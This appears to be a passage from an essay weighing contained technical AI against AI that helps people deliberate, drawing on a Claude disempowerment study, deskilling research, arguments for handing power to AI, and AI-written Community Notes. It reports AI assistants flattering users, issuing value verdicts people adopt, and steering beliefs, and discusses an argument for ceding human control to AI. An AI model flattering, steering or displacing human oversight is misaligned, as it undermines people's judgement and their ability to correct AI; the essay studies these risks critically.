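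The differences between topics are large enough that they would probably remain even if the estimates were quite inaccurate. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. For software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations, the figure was below 1 percent. This gives some support to people who want AI to stick to technical problems, though the gap is partly a result of the definitions, since a request to fix a bug seldom involves anyone's values.

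The researchers also graded four *amplifying factors*, which don't count as disempowerment but might make it more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance in 1 in 2,500, and treating Claude as an absolute authority in 1 in 3,900. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Distortion was generally more common where these factors were stronger, but that doesn't show that they caused it. A person in crisis may also have good reason to rely on whatever help is available.

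Claude seldom had to push its judgement on users. They asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and rarely objected when it gave a verdict on their partner or a script for a breakup. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, but stayed high when users had taken on false beliefs. In the same sample, conversations with disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this was because people, Claude or the mix of users leaving ratings had changed.

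If developers trained directly on users' thumbs-up ratings, they would probably get more disempowering answers. Anthropic trains with a preference model, which predicts the answers people prefer, and the researchers tested one on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering ones were. That is better than raw user ratings would suggest, but the model did not discourage such answers either.

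### Finding polyps and learning to program

The Claude study is about ceding authority and offers almost no evidence about skill, because a single conversation doesn't show what a person could have done alone. The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. Before the centers introduced the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found at least one in 22.4 percent.

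The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and the comparison covered only about three months on each side. It seems unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in that time. They may have searched less carefully after getting used to AI help. This wasn't an experiment, so other changes may also have contributed to the drop. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning against concluding that AI alone caused it.

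A later trial in Norway found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

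| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using the software than before. The result for the inexperienced doctors is uncertain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the likely range of the effect includes a small decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. However, the two studies differ in ways that could matter. The Norwegian measure excluded the smallest growths, which are probably the easiest to miss. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with help and days without it, and people may relax most when help is only sometimes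 available. Mori worked on both studies, so loyalty to a theory is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

Even if the Polish drop is real, the software might be worth having. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic's rate rises 8.1 points when the software is on and falls 6 when it is off, its overall rate improves if the software is on more than about 43 percent of the time (6 ÷ 14.1). The numbers come from different studies, so this is only a rough guide.

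A polyp detector is about as contained as AI can be. It marks spots on images of a bowel and gives no advice about how to live. Restricting AI to contained problems therefore doesn't prevent dependence. People can also come to depend on the results of contained AI. If AI designs most new antibiotics for twenty years, few chemists will know how to find one without it. An antibiotic such as NG1 would still kill bacteria if every computer failed, but there might be nobody able to replace it once resistance spread. However, people can anticipate this kind of dependence. They know roughly which skill they are losing, they can pay some chemists to stay in practice, and they can use laboratory tests to check whether those chemists still have the skill.

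Relying on AI could keep people from learning a skill, which is different from losing one they already have. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The biggest gap was in finding errors in code, the skill people need most for checking what an AI has written. The group without AI may have done better at this because they had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

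An early pilot of this experiment gave some unplanned evidence of reliance. About 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, the researchers strictly warned people not to use it, and about a quarter still did.

### Explanations or answers

The average in Shen and Tamkin's experiment hides very different ways of using the assistant. They watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

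| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

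The last pattern was almost the same as the first, except that people went back and asked why the code worked. Two people are far too few to establish anything, and since people chose their own approach, the curious ones might have scored well anyway. But research in schools suggests something similar. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that AI improved students' work while they had it, but results were mixed once they had to work alone. Tutoring tools that gave step-by-step reasoning looked more promising than general tools that gave answers.

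The Stanford group updated its review in November. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026) reports that the number of studies able to test cause and effect had grown from 20 to 52, but only five of the new ones on students took place in American schools. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither helped consistently. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), the economist David Deming writes that he read more than 75 studies and became more hopeful than he had been in January, when the few good ones showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning.

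Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 were positive, but the auditors found serious flaws in them. The smaller body of careful studies is a better guide, and it suggests that design matters but doesn't show how much.

In Helen's case, this favors an AI that asks what she thinks she owes her father, or explains why people disagree about it, over one that writes the message telling him to move. If she wants a recommendation, she could get one and then make the AI defend it, as the two best programmers did with their code. But while a programmer who accepts a bad explanation soon has a program that doesn't run, Helen could accept a bad explanation of her duties, feel that she understands them much better, and never discover the mistake. The Claude ratings also suggest that people often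 want a verdict, so a developer whose AI asks questions instead may lose them to one whose AI gives verdicts.

### Practice in moral judgement

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that people could lose moral skills much as craftsmen lost theirs to machines. On her account, good judgement depends on smaller skills, such as noticing that someone is hurt or working out what fairness requires in an unusual case. People acquire these by practicing in situations that call for them. If machines handle those situations instead, adults may get worse at judging and children may never become good at it. One of her examples was care, since someone who looks after a frail parent gets a lot of practice in patience and in reading another person's needs, and would lose that practice if a robot did all the work. Vallor didn't think decline was inevitable, and she allowed that technology could also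 build moral skill.

Her argument is plausible for skills that people rarely use. A health official might write rules for a last-resort antibiotic twice in a career, so leaving one set to an AI removes half the practice. The argument is weaker for everyday fairness and kindness, which people practice all day with colleagues, children and other drivers. Only an enormous amount of AI advice would displace that practice, although some of the heaviest users in the Claude study seemed to be getting close to that amount, including one who asked whether to shower or eat first.

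There is almost no direct evidence on how AI affects moral skill. The Claude study didn't follow people over time, and spotting polyps and writing code are different abilities from working out what one owes a parent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that even for ordinary skills, controlled experiments can measure learning but not at the scale at which people now use AI, while records of use cover that scale but don't measure learning. Moral skill is even harder to measure, because researchers would first have to agree on what counts as good judgement.

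Philosophers also disagree about whether it is wrong to take moral views on trust. Suppose Helen believed it would be wrong to press her father to move, but only because a reliable source had told her so, and she couldn't say why it was wrong. Many people find this odd, though almost nobody minds believing a doctor about a drug dose. Alison Hills, like Landes and colleagues, argues that people should understand the reasons for themselves, which they can't do just by taking someone's word. Paulina Sliwa defends moral trust, arguing that people ask for moral advice all the time and are often right to follow it, especially when they know that anger or self-interest is distorting their own view. If Helen is furious with her brother about money, a fair-minded friend may see what she owes him better than she does.

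Sliwa seems right about single decisions, and Hills about decisions over a lifetime. A person who does the right thing on a friend's word has still treated the people affected well. But someone who never understands why those actions are right would have to ask every time, and would have no good way to choose whom to ask.

The most natural reply to worries about depending on AI is that people have always relied on teachers, clergy and friends. That is true, and nobody thinks a child should work out morality alone. But it isn't entirely reassuring, since people have also followed clergy and teachers into cruelty. AI advice differs in practical ways too. A friend has probably met Helen's father and will have to live with it if the advice is bad. Friends get tired of being asked, so Helen has to decide some things herself. A chatbot will answer at any hour, however often she asks, and a great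 many other people are asking it the same question.

### The case for handing over

Some people think the real mistake would be to keep human judgement in charge. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. His case has four main premises:

1. AI can become much better than people at making decisions. It can be more intelligent and faster, and also more virtuous, because developers can shape its character on purpose while evolution was indifferent to ours.
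2. Most of the good that the future could contain depends on hard moral questions that people probably won't get right by themselves.
3. If AI only gave advice, people would ignore the parts they disliked.
4. Keeping people in charge wouldn't preserve today's values, because values drift over long periods unless somebody locks them in, and that would be worse.

His example for the second premise is the question of when it is good to create more people. Under one theory, a world is better the more total wellbeing it contains. Under another, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. He thinks the best world under the second theory might achieve about 1 percent of the value possible under the first, while the best world under the first might be actively bad under the second.

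He doesn't want to hand over power to today's systems. He would first require strong evidence that the AI wasn't scheming, was good at philosophy and had stable preferences. It should also be willing to keep revising its values and have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. Before the full transfer, people would spend a period consulting AI on important decisions.

He considers the objection that this would take away people's say in their own future. Part of his answer is a deal in which people keep the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. He also argues that conscious digital minds could one day vastly outnumber humans, so refusing them power would disenfranchise far more beings. That is a serious point if such minds are possible and matter morally. But whether they matter is one of the questions he wants AI to answer, so people would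 need at least a tentative answer of their own before this argument could give them a reason to hand over power.

The third premise has some support from medicine. In the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases, doctors without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players ever. Sánchez also describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors who had been trained to use AI. So people can ignore good advice and follow bad advice, and adding a person to the process doesn't guarantee safety.

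Handing over power to AI could be very hard to undo. Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving it with people carries the same kind of risk, since people have locked in terrible institutions for centuries. If the transfer comes early, he would like a legal process for people to take back control, something like a constitutional convention. In an interview with him, Forethought raised the alternative that we should "tie ourselves to the mast" and give up the power to change our minds.

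The two risks don't look equal, because people who keep power can still hand it over later. Once they have handed it over, they can get it back only if the AI honors the agreement, and they can use it only if they still know how to govern. After fifty years of AI running the ministries, there might be nobody alive with experience of governing, so a legally temporary transfer could become permanent.

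A right to take back control would also undercut his main reason for transferring it to the AI. He expects the AI's most valuable decisions to be the ones people most oppose, such as spending heavily to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If people could take back control whenever they were outraged, they would reverse those decisions first. Without that right, though, they would have no protection against an AI that was wrong. He can compromise, for instance by making the process slow, but any increase in safety would mean losing some of the benefit.

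His comparison with Carlsen leaves out how people know that Carlsen is good. Carlsen wins games, and even a beginner can see who won. Researchers could likewise score GPT-4 against the doctors because the cases had known diagnoses. There is no similar way to check the claim that wild animals matter far more than people think. An AI that understood morality better than humans and an AI that had gone subtly wrong could both make that claim, with arguments that most people couldn't fault. One of his conditions is that the AI should sometimes hold moral views that people don't, and a mistaken AI would easily meet it.

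He suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better than the best of them. They could probably rule out a bad philosopher, but they would be judging work beyond their own level, and their judgement would also reflect the views of their time. If an AI had told a slave-owning society to free its slaves, that society's respected thinkers might well have rated it poorly. This supports his argument that people shouldn't trust their own moral views, but it also weakens his plan for choosing a replacement, because the same people would have to choose it. His trial run has a similar problem. An AI that ran a company well for ten years would have shown that it could plan, manage and keep its promises, but not that it was right about moral questions such as those concerning wild animals.

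## Which should come first

Few people who want AI to solve only contained problems would refuse all its help with hard decisions forever, and people who want AI to support deliberation also want new antibiotics. Much of the dispute is therefore about which should come first. The order matters because the tools people have working before the most powerful systems arrive will affect how well they handle those systems.

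### What low-autonomy AI leaves to people

In 2019, Wei Dai compared five "success stories" for AI safety, or ways a line of safety research could lead to a good future. Three use AI with little autonomy. A *pivotal tool* performs one decisive but limited act, such as stopping anyone else from building dangerous AI, and then waits for instructions. An *interim quality-of-life improver* cures diseases and solves technical problems while the major powers hold back stronger AI, which gives researchers time to make it safe. A *research assistant* helps a leading project with its research so that the project can extend its lead.

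| | Pivotal tool | Interim quality-of-life improver | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low | Low | Low |
| Reliance on human safety | High | Medium | Medium |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | Yes | No |

"Human safety" concerns the people in charge, including whether they judge well and whether power would corrupt them. The ratings are Dai's subjective estimates, and he invited readers to dispute them. He rated only one of the five stories low on this row, the one in which a fully autonomous AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values. He also rated that one the hardest to make safe.

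An AI that makes few decisions leaves the rest to people, who can still cause disaster with what it gives them. The pivotal tool is the extreme case, because a single group would control something powerful enough to change the world and would have to use it well.

The interim quality-of-life improver is the closest of the three to contained AI as its supporters describe it, and it is the only one that assumes strong global coordination. Without that coordination, a less careful developer could build the stronger system while everyone else waited. Dai thought he got the idea from Rohin Shah, who replied that the amount of coordination was "more of a free variable". If the limited AI were about as competitive as unrestricted AI, the plan might need very little coordination. That hope was reasonable in 2019, but it looks much weaker now that agents have won most of the market for general-purpose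 systems, as Gwern predicted.

### Limits now, reflection later

The fullest version of "contained first" ends in a long reflection, which people would begin once they had limited AI and made themselves safe from catastrophe. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill promoted the idea. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposed lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. The idea appeals because even a thousand years is short compared with how long civilization could last, so little is lost by waiting if it prevents a permanent mistake.

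The plan works only if the limit on AI holds for as long as people need it. Suppose the limit has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), through a war, a secret project or a change of government. Then it has an 82 percent chance of lasting 20 years (0.99^20), a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For even odds of lasting a thousand years, the yearly chance of collapse would have to be below about 1 in 1,400. No arms treaty has been tested for nearly that long.

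Aguirre's limits on computing power might support a pause of a few decades, during which researchers could learn to build AI that people can trust. But a long reflection lasting a few millennia would need either an extraordinarily stable world or some other way to prevent disaster once the limits fail.

People also have to use the time well. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson worries that the reflection would be too stable. He predicts that people would get used to a static world of value discussion, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it took a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the reflection might go on forever, causing the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

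*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a related concern that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This concern has some merit, because people often learn what they value by trying things, and a society that forbade large experiments would have fewer chances to find out it was wrong. But the strength of the objection depends on how much the limits cover. A world that held back only the most capable AI could still change its cities, families and laws, and argue about the results.

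MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. In a January 2026 piece for Forethought, he uses the broader term *viatopia* for a state that puts humanity in a good position to reach an excellent future. His analogy is a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. This broader goal is less vulnerable to Hanson's objection, since a society can keep its options open without stopping everything. It is also vaguer, because people would have to agree on which changes close off options.

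The remaining premise, that technical AI won't itself force irreversible decisions during the wait, seems the weakest. If a ministry gives NG1 to everyone and the bacteria become resistant, later reflection won't make the drug work again. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that people may also need to reflect before they make themselves immortal. A drug that greatly extended life would be an ordinary success for contained AI, with a target that a laboratory could check. It would also raise the question of whether rulers, judges and owners of large fortunes should stay in place for three hundred years, and they might be too entrenched to remove by the time anyone settled it.

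Hanson doubts that anyone could prevent practically irreversible change for centuries in any world like ours, though he allows that people might slow it in a few areas for a limited time. A supporter of contained AI could accept this and also restrict the most consequential technical results, for instance by licensing life-extending drugs. But somebody would have to decide which results were too consequential to release, and that is as hard as any decision the plan was meant to postpone.

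Most versions of the plan allow people to have help with their reflection. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker quotes a definition from the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford, under which humanity might work out what is valuable "with the aid of improved cognitive ability". If AI supplies some of that ability, the second stage of "contained first" includes AI helping people deliberate. Its supporters then need a reason to think this help will be safer later, such as better ways to check what a model is doing. They also need a way to make the earlier decisions without that help.

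### Why some people want help early

Forethought argues that the order of AI's effects deserves as much attention as their timing. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three possible paths:

1. In a *silent intelligence explosion*, AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligent agents. The institutions that have to deal with them are much like today's.
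2. In a *turbocharged economy*, AI speeds up business and research first. Society gets richer and gains practice with advanced technology, but it may also face mass unemployment, very concentrated wealth and new weapons.
3. On the *epistemics first* path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. By the time stronger systems arrive, people may understand their situation better and be able to make agreements that are now out of reach.

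One view is that people can influence which path the world takes by speeding up some uses of AI relative to others. One reason to concentrate on early changes is that only people today can shape what happens first, while people in ten years can still work on problems that arrive in fifteen, and may have a great deal of AI labor to help.

If progress is so fast that superintelligence arrives before anyone adopts the new tools, work on them is wasted. Forethought answers that technology rarely advances in huge jumps and that today's systems already seem close to what many of the tools need. The events of 2026 only partly support this. AI had large effects before superintelligence, but they came first in software and mathematics, while most of the tools for negotiation and collective decisions are still sketches. Without a deliberate effort to change the order, technical work seems to come first.

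Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the most direct case for speeding up protective uses of AI. When AI is improving quickly, its abilities can change a lot in a few months, so a small speed-up could make a protective tool available before the danger it protects against. For example, better screening of DNA orders helps most if it arrives before AI that can design a pandemic virus. One organization can also speed up a useful tool on its own, whereas slowing down a dangerous one may require everyone to agree. Forethought suggests that perhaps 30 percent of the people working on existential risk should already be making such tools a focus.

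### Tools that could make limits possible

Supporters of contained AI have their own reason to want some of these tools early, because their plan needs governments or companies to agree to a limit and keep to it. Forecasting tools that both sides trusted could give them a shared understanding of the danger. Negotiating software could search through far more possible deals than diplomats could. AI inspectors could check a rival's computing centers and report only whether the rival was keeping the agreement.

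An invented example shows how much verification could matter. Suppose a government gains 5 points if it and its rival both limit AI, gains nothing if it races, and loses 20 if it limits AI while the rival secretly races. If it thinks the rival will limit AI with probability *q*, its expected gain from limiting AI is 5*q* − 20(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above 0.8. At 60 percent confidence, the government expects to lose 5 points by limiting AI, so it races, even though both sides would be better off if both limited AI. If inspections raise its confidence to 90 percent, it expects to gain 2.5 points, so it limits AI.

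This is the easy case, because both governments want the agreement. If each would prefer to race while the other held back, confidence in the other's restraint would make cheating more tempting, so the agreement would also need penalties. Verification would still be useful, because governments can't punish violations they haven't detected.

The tools that would help most with a treaty are among the furthest from ready. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* considers fast AI facilitation of group discussions fairly feasible, partly because the Habermas Machine already does a version of it. For automated negotiation, it says that the security needed for high-stakes uses isn't possible today, and that nobody has worked out how to make an AI serve its client's real interests instead of flattering the client. It suggests practicing on small matters first, such as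 the temperature of an office. That is a long way from an arms agreement, where a government asked to let a rival's AI into its computing centers would want very strong proof that the AI couldn't leak information.

This kind of verification is fairly narrow. An AI inspector that counted chips and reported yes or no would need little knowledge of anyone's values, so even a strict supporter of contained AI could allow it. But a negotiating assistant has to learn what each side wants, fears and would give up, so it needs the sort of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. That suggests building inspectors before negotiators, though an agreement needs both.

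### What the fellowship produced

The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start new organizations, tried to move this work from sketches to products through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*. The fellowship offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each for 12 weeks, from July to October 2025. The Foundation feared that leaders facing rapid change would misunderstand their situation or fail to coordinate, and steer the world into catastrophe. It hoped that better tools would defuse races between developers and stop small groups from exploiting people who were less organized.

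One project to come out of it addresses the problem of telling help from steering. In a deliberative poll, organizers ask people for their opinions on some proposals, have them discuss the proposals with others, and then ask again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses the results of four such polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. They cover 65 proposals on 12 topics in democratic reform, climate and energy, and relations between humans and AI. The paper compares the changes of opinion in those polls with the changes that language models produced in a randomized experiment on the same proposals. If discussion with other citizens raised support for a proposal and conversations with an AI lowered it, that would be a reason to look closely at what the AI was telling people.

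This gives researchers an outside standard, which the tests of steering mostly lacked, but it is imperfect. A group of citizens can share a mistake, and the organizers of a poll choose its questions. An AI could also move people in the same direction as a poll by bad means, such as invented statistics. The comparison is most useful for detecting an AI that consistently moves people in a direction that discussion with each other would not.

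The best evidence of use comes from fact-checking. On X, formerly Twitter, users can write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X displays one only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In 2025, X began to let AI write notes too, while people still rated them. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* reports that a bot the Foundation helped fund wrote the first AI note to reach the public. When enough users ask for a note on a post, the bot searches the web, drafts a note, checks that the page it cites supports it, and filters out weak drafts. People saw its notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks.

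Young called the bot mediocre at that stage. It was too quick to write that something hadn't happened when its brief search found no report of it.

Other people's bots soon joined. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by an American think tank, covers all of them from September 2025 to March 2026:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share that X displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
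| Share displayed, among notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings needed for each displayed note | 304 | 908 |

The comparison probably favors the AI writers. They can only submit notes on posts they classify as misleading, while about 18 percent of human notes defend a post or just add context, and raters may see less need for those. Young's bot also worked only on posts where users had already asked for a note. Even so, AI did better in every main subject area, including politics, where X displayed 15.8 percent of AI notes and 5.7 percent of human notes. This is a real success for deliberation support that informs people, with human raters deciding what the public sees.

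But raters can follow a link to check the date of a photograph, and these figures don't show that AI could help them decide how much a country owes refugees.

### When building the tools gets easy

If AI will soon be able to build such tools by itself, there may seem little point in hurrying. Forethought's 2026 article *AI for AI for Epistemics* partly accepts this. A few years ago, language models weren't good enough for many of the tools. Now the main obstacle is often that nobody has done the development work, and AI is taking over more of that work. The article predicts that other obstacles will matter more as this happens.

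Building AI tools for reasoning takes computing power, and somebody has to pay for the AI labor that designs and tests them. It also takes trust, since even an excellent tool doesn't help people who won't use it. The hardest requirement may be ground truth, an independent way to know whether an answer is right. Tools that clarify concepts lack the ground truth that forecasting tools have, and training them on what users find helpful could make them very good at producing a satisfying feeling of clarity, whether or not the answers are right.

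Forethought sees two main dangers in moving fast without solving these problems. Tools could lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing, and a government might end up giving power to digital minds that feel nothing, or mistreating ones that can feel. People could also come to trust a tool that doesn't deserve it, then keep using it because it recommends itself. Forethought would still start early, because some tool will have a first-mover advantage anyway, and if everyone who worries about misplaced trust holds back, somebody less worried will build it.

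This seems right for fact-checking and forecasting, where a bad tool's errors eventually show up in its record, but much less convincing for tools that help people with values. Millions of people could come to trust an early tool for moral reflection before anyone knew how to test it, and there would be no clear way to show that a later tool was better. The article itself raises the concern that tools for conceptual research might catch on too easily.

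Community Notes already shows how fast people's reliance can become concentrated. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of the notes visible on X, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. X had presented the program as a way to bring more voices into fact-checking. Most of the bots are anonymous, and Indicator found that they favor languages and topics that reflect how their makers set them up. But researchers could discover this because X publishes its data. Forethought wants all such tools to be this open, so that outsiders can check which ones deserve trust. It also suggests that groups with good motives but little money concentrate on testing other people's tools, which costs less than building their own.

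### Collusion and computing power

A tool that helps people coordinate will help whoever uses it. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the possible uses of confidential coordination, and warns that AI companies could collude against everyone else. Software for making binding commitments could also help one side make a threat of harm believable, or let a generation bind its descendants to choices it was not wise enough to make.

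Honest groups may gain more than conspirators from AI facilitation. Three conspirators have only three pairs of people who need to understand each other, but a town meeting of 300 has 44,850. Small groups can already coordinate in a single conversation, so easier facilitation helps large ones most. Tools for confidential negotiation would help plotters more, because plotters badly need to share information without exposure, while a public assembly can deliberate in the open. This favors building open facilitation first and treating confidential negotiation with much more suspicion, even though a treaty on AI would probably need some confidentiality.

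Computing power is a harder problem. If anyone with enough of it can build strong tools, the best ones will belong to large companies and rich governments. A company with better forecasts than its rivals could make more money, buy more computing power and improve its forecasts further. Public access to the tools would help, but a firm that can run a thousand times as many analyses as a citizens' group will still learn more. Contained AI has the same problem, since having more chips is also an advantage in drug design and weapons research. But deliberation support may not spread power more evenly without public money or rules about access.

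### How much risk the benefit could justify

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides would have to disagree about. Suppose the chance of a good transition to powerful AI is 0.30 without deliberation support and 0.45 with support that works. Suppose also that support has a probability *r* of steering people so badly wrong that the transition fails. With support, the chance of a good transition is then 0.45 × (1 − *r*), which is better than 0.30 only if

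*r* < 1 − 0.30/0.45 = 1/3.

Support raises the chance to 0.36 if the risk of steering is 20 percent, but lowers it to 0.27 if the risk is 40 percent. Someone who thinks good tools would help much less should accept much less risk. If good tools would raise the chance only from 0.30 to 0.33, support improves it only when *r* is below about 9 percent.

The model assumes that people who have been steered have no chance of a good outcome. If they still had a 0.10 chance, because they might notice in time, support would be worthwhile up to a risk of about 43 percent. The model treats the benefit and the risk as independent, but both depend on trust. A tool that everyone ignores does neither good nor harm. As people rely on it more, they gain more if it is right and lose more if it is wrong. *r* should also include only the risk that support adds, since general chatbots already influence people's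 values and would go on doing so if nobody built anything better.

The model's most important omission for the question of order is the choice to wait. Suppose the risk is 20 percent now, and ten years of research on contained systems would cut it to 10 percent. Support now gives a 0.36 chance of a good transition. Support in ten years gives 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 if it arrives before the big decisions and 0.30 if it comes too late. Waiting is better only if the chance of being too late is below about 43 percent. Somebody who expects the decisive years soon should therefore want support early even if it is riskier, while somebody confident in a long pause should prefer to wait. Researchers cannot yet reliably measure *r* or the chance of being too late.

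### A billion users already

People already use AI for both purposes, although both orders assume they haven't started. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users. Limiting AI to contained problems would now mean taking away help that people already have. A government could order companies to make their assistants decline questions about values, but it couldn't recall the open models that people have already downloaded. It would also have to explain to somebody like Helen why she may ask an AI about hip fractures but not about her father.

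American law isn't moving toward restricting general AI to tools or keeping it away from questions of value. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, contains no such restriction either. It is voluntary, and its first deadlines concern internal safety teams and outside auditors.

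A government that wanted "contained first" could still limit unreleased systems, especially agents, and leave today's assistants alone. That would be far easier than withdrawing them, and it would preserve much of what Aguirre wants. But people would keep asking those assistants about their own values during the pause, so developers would still have to test the assistants for flattery and steering before the later stage when AI was supposed to start helping people deliberate.
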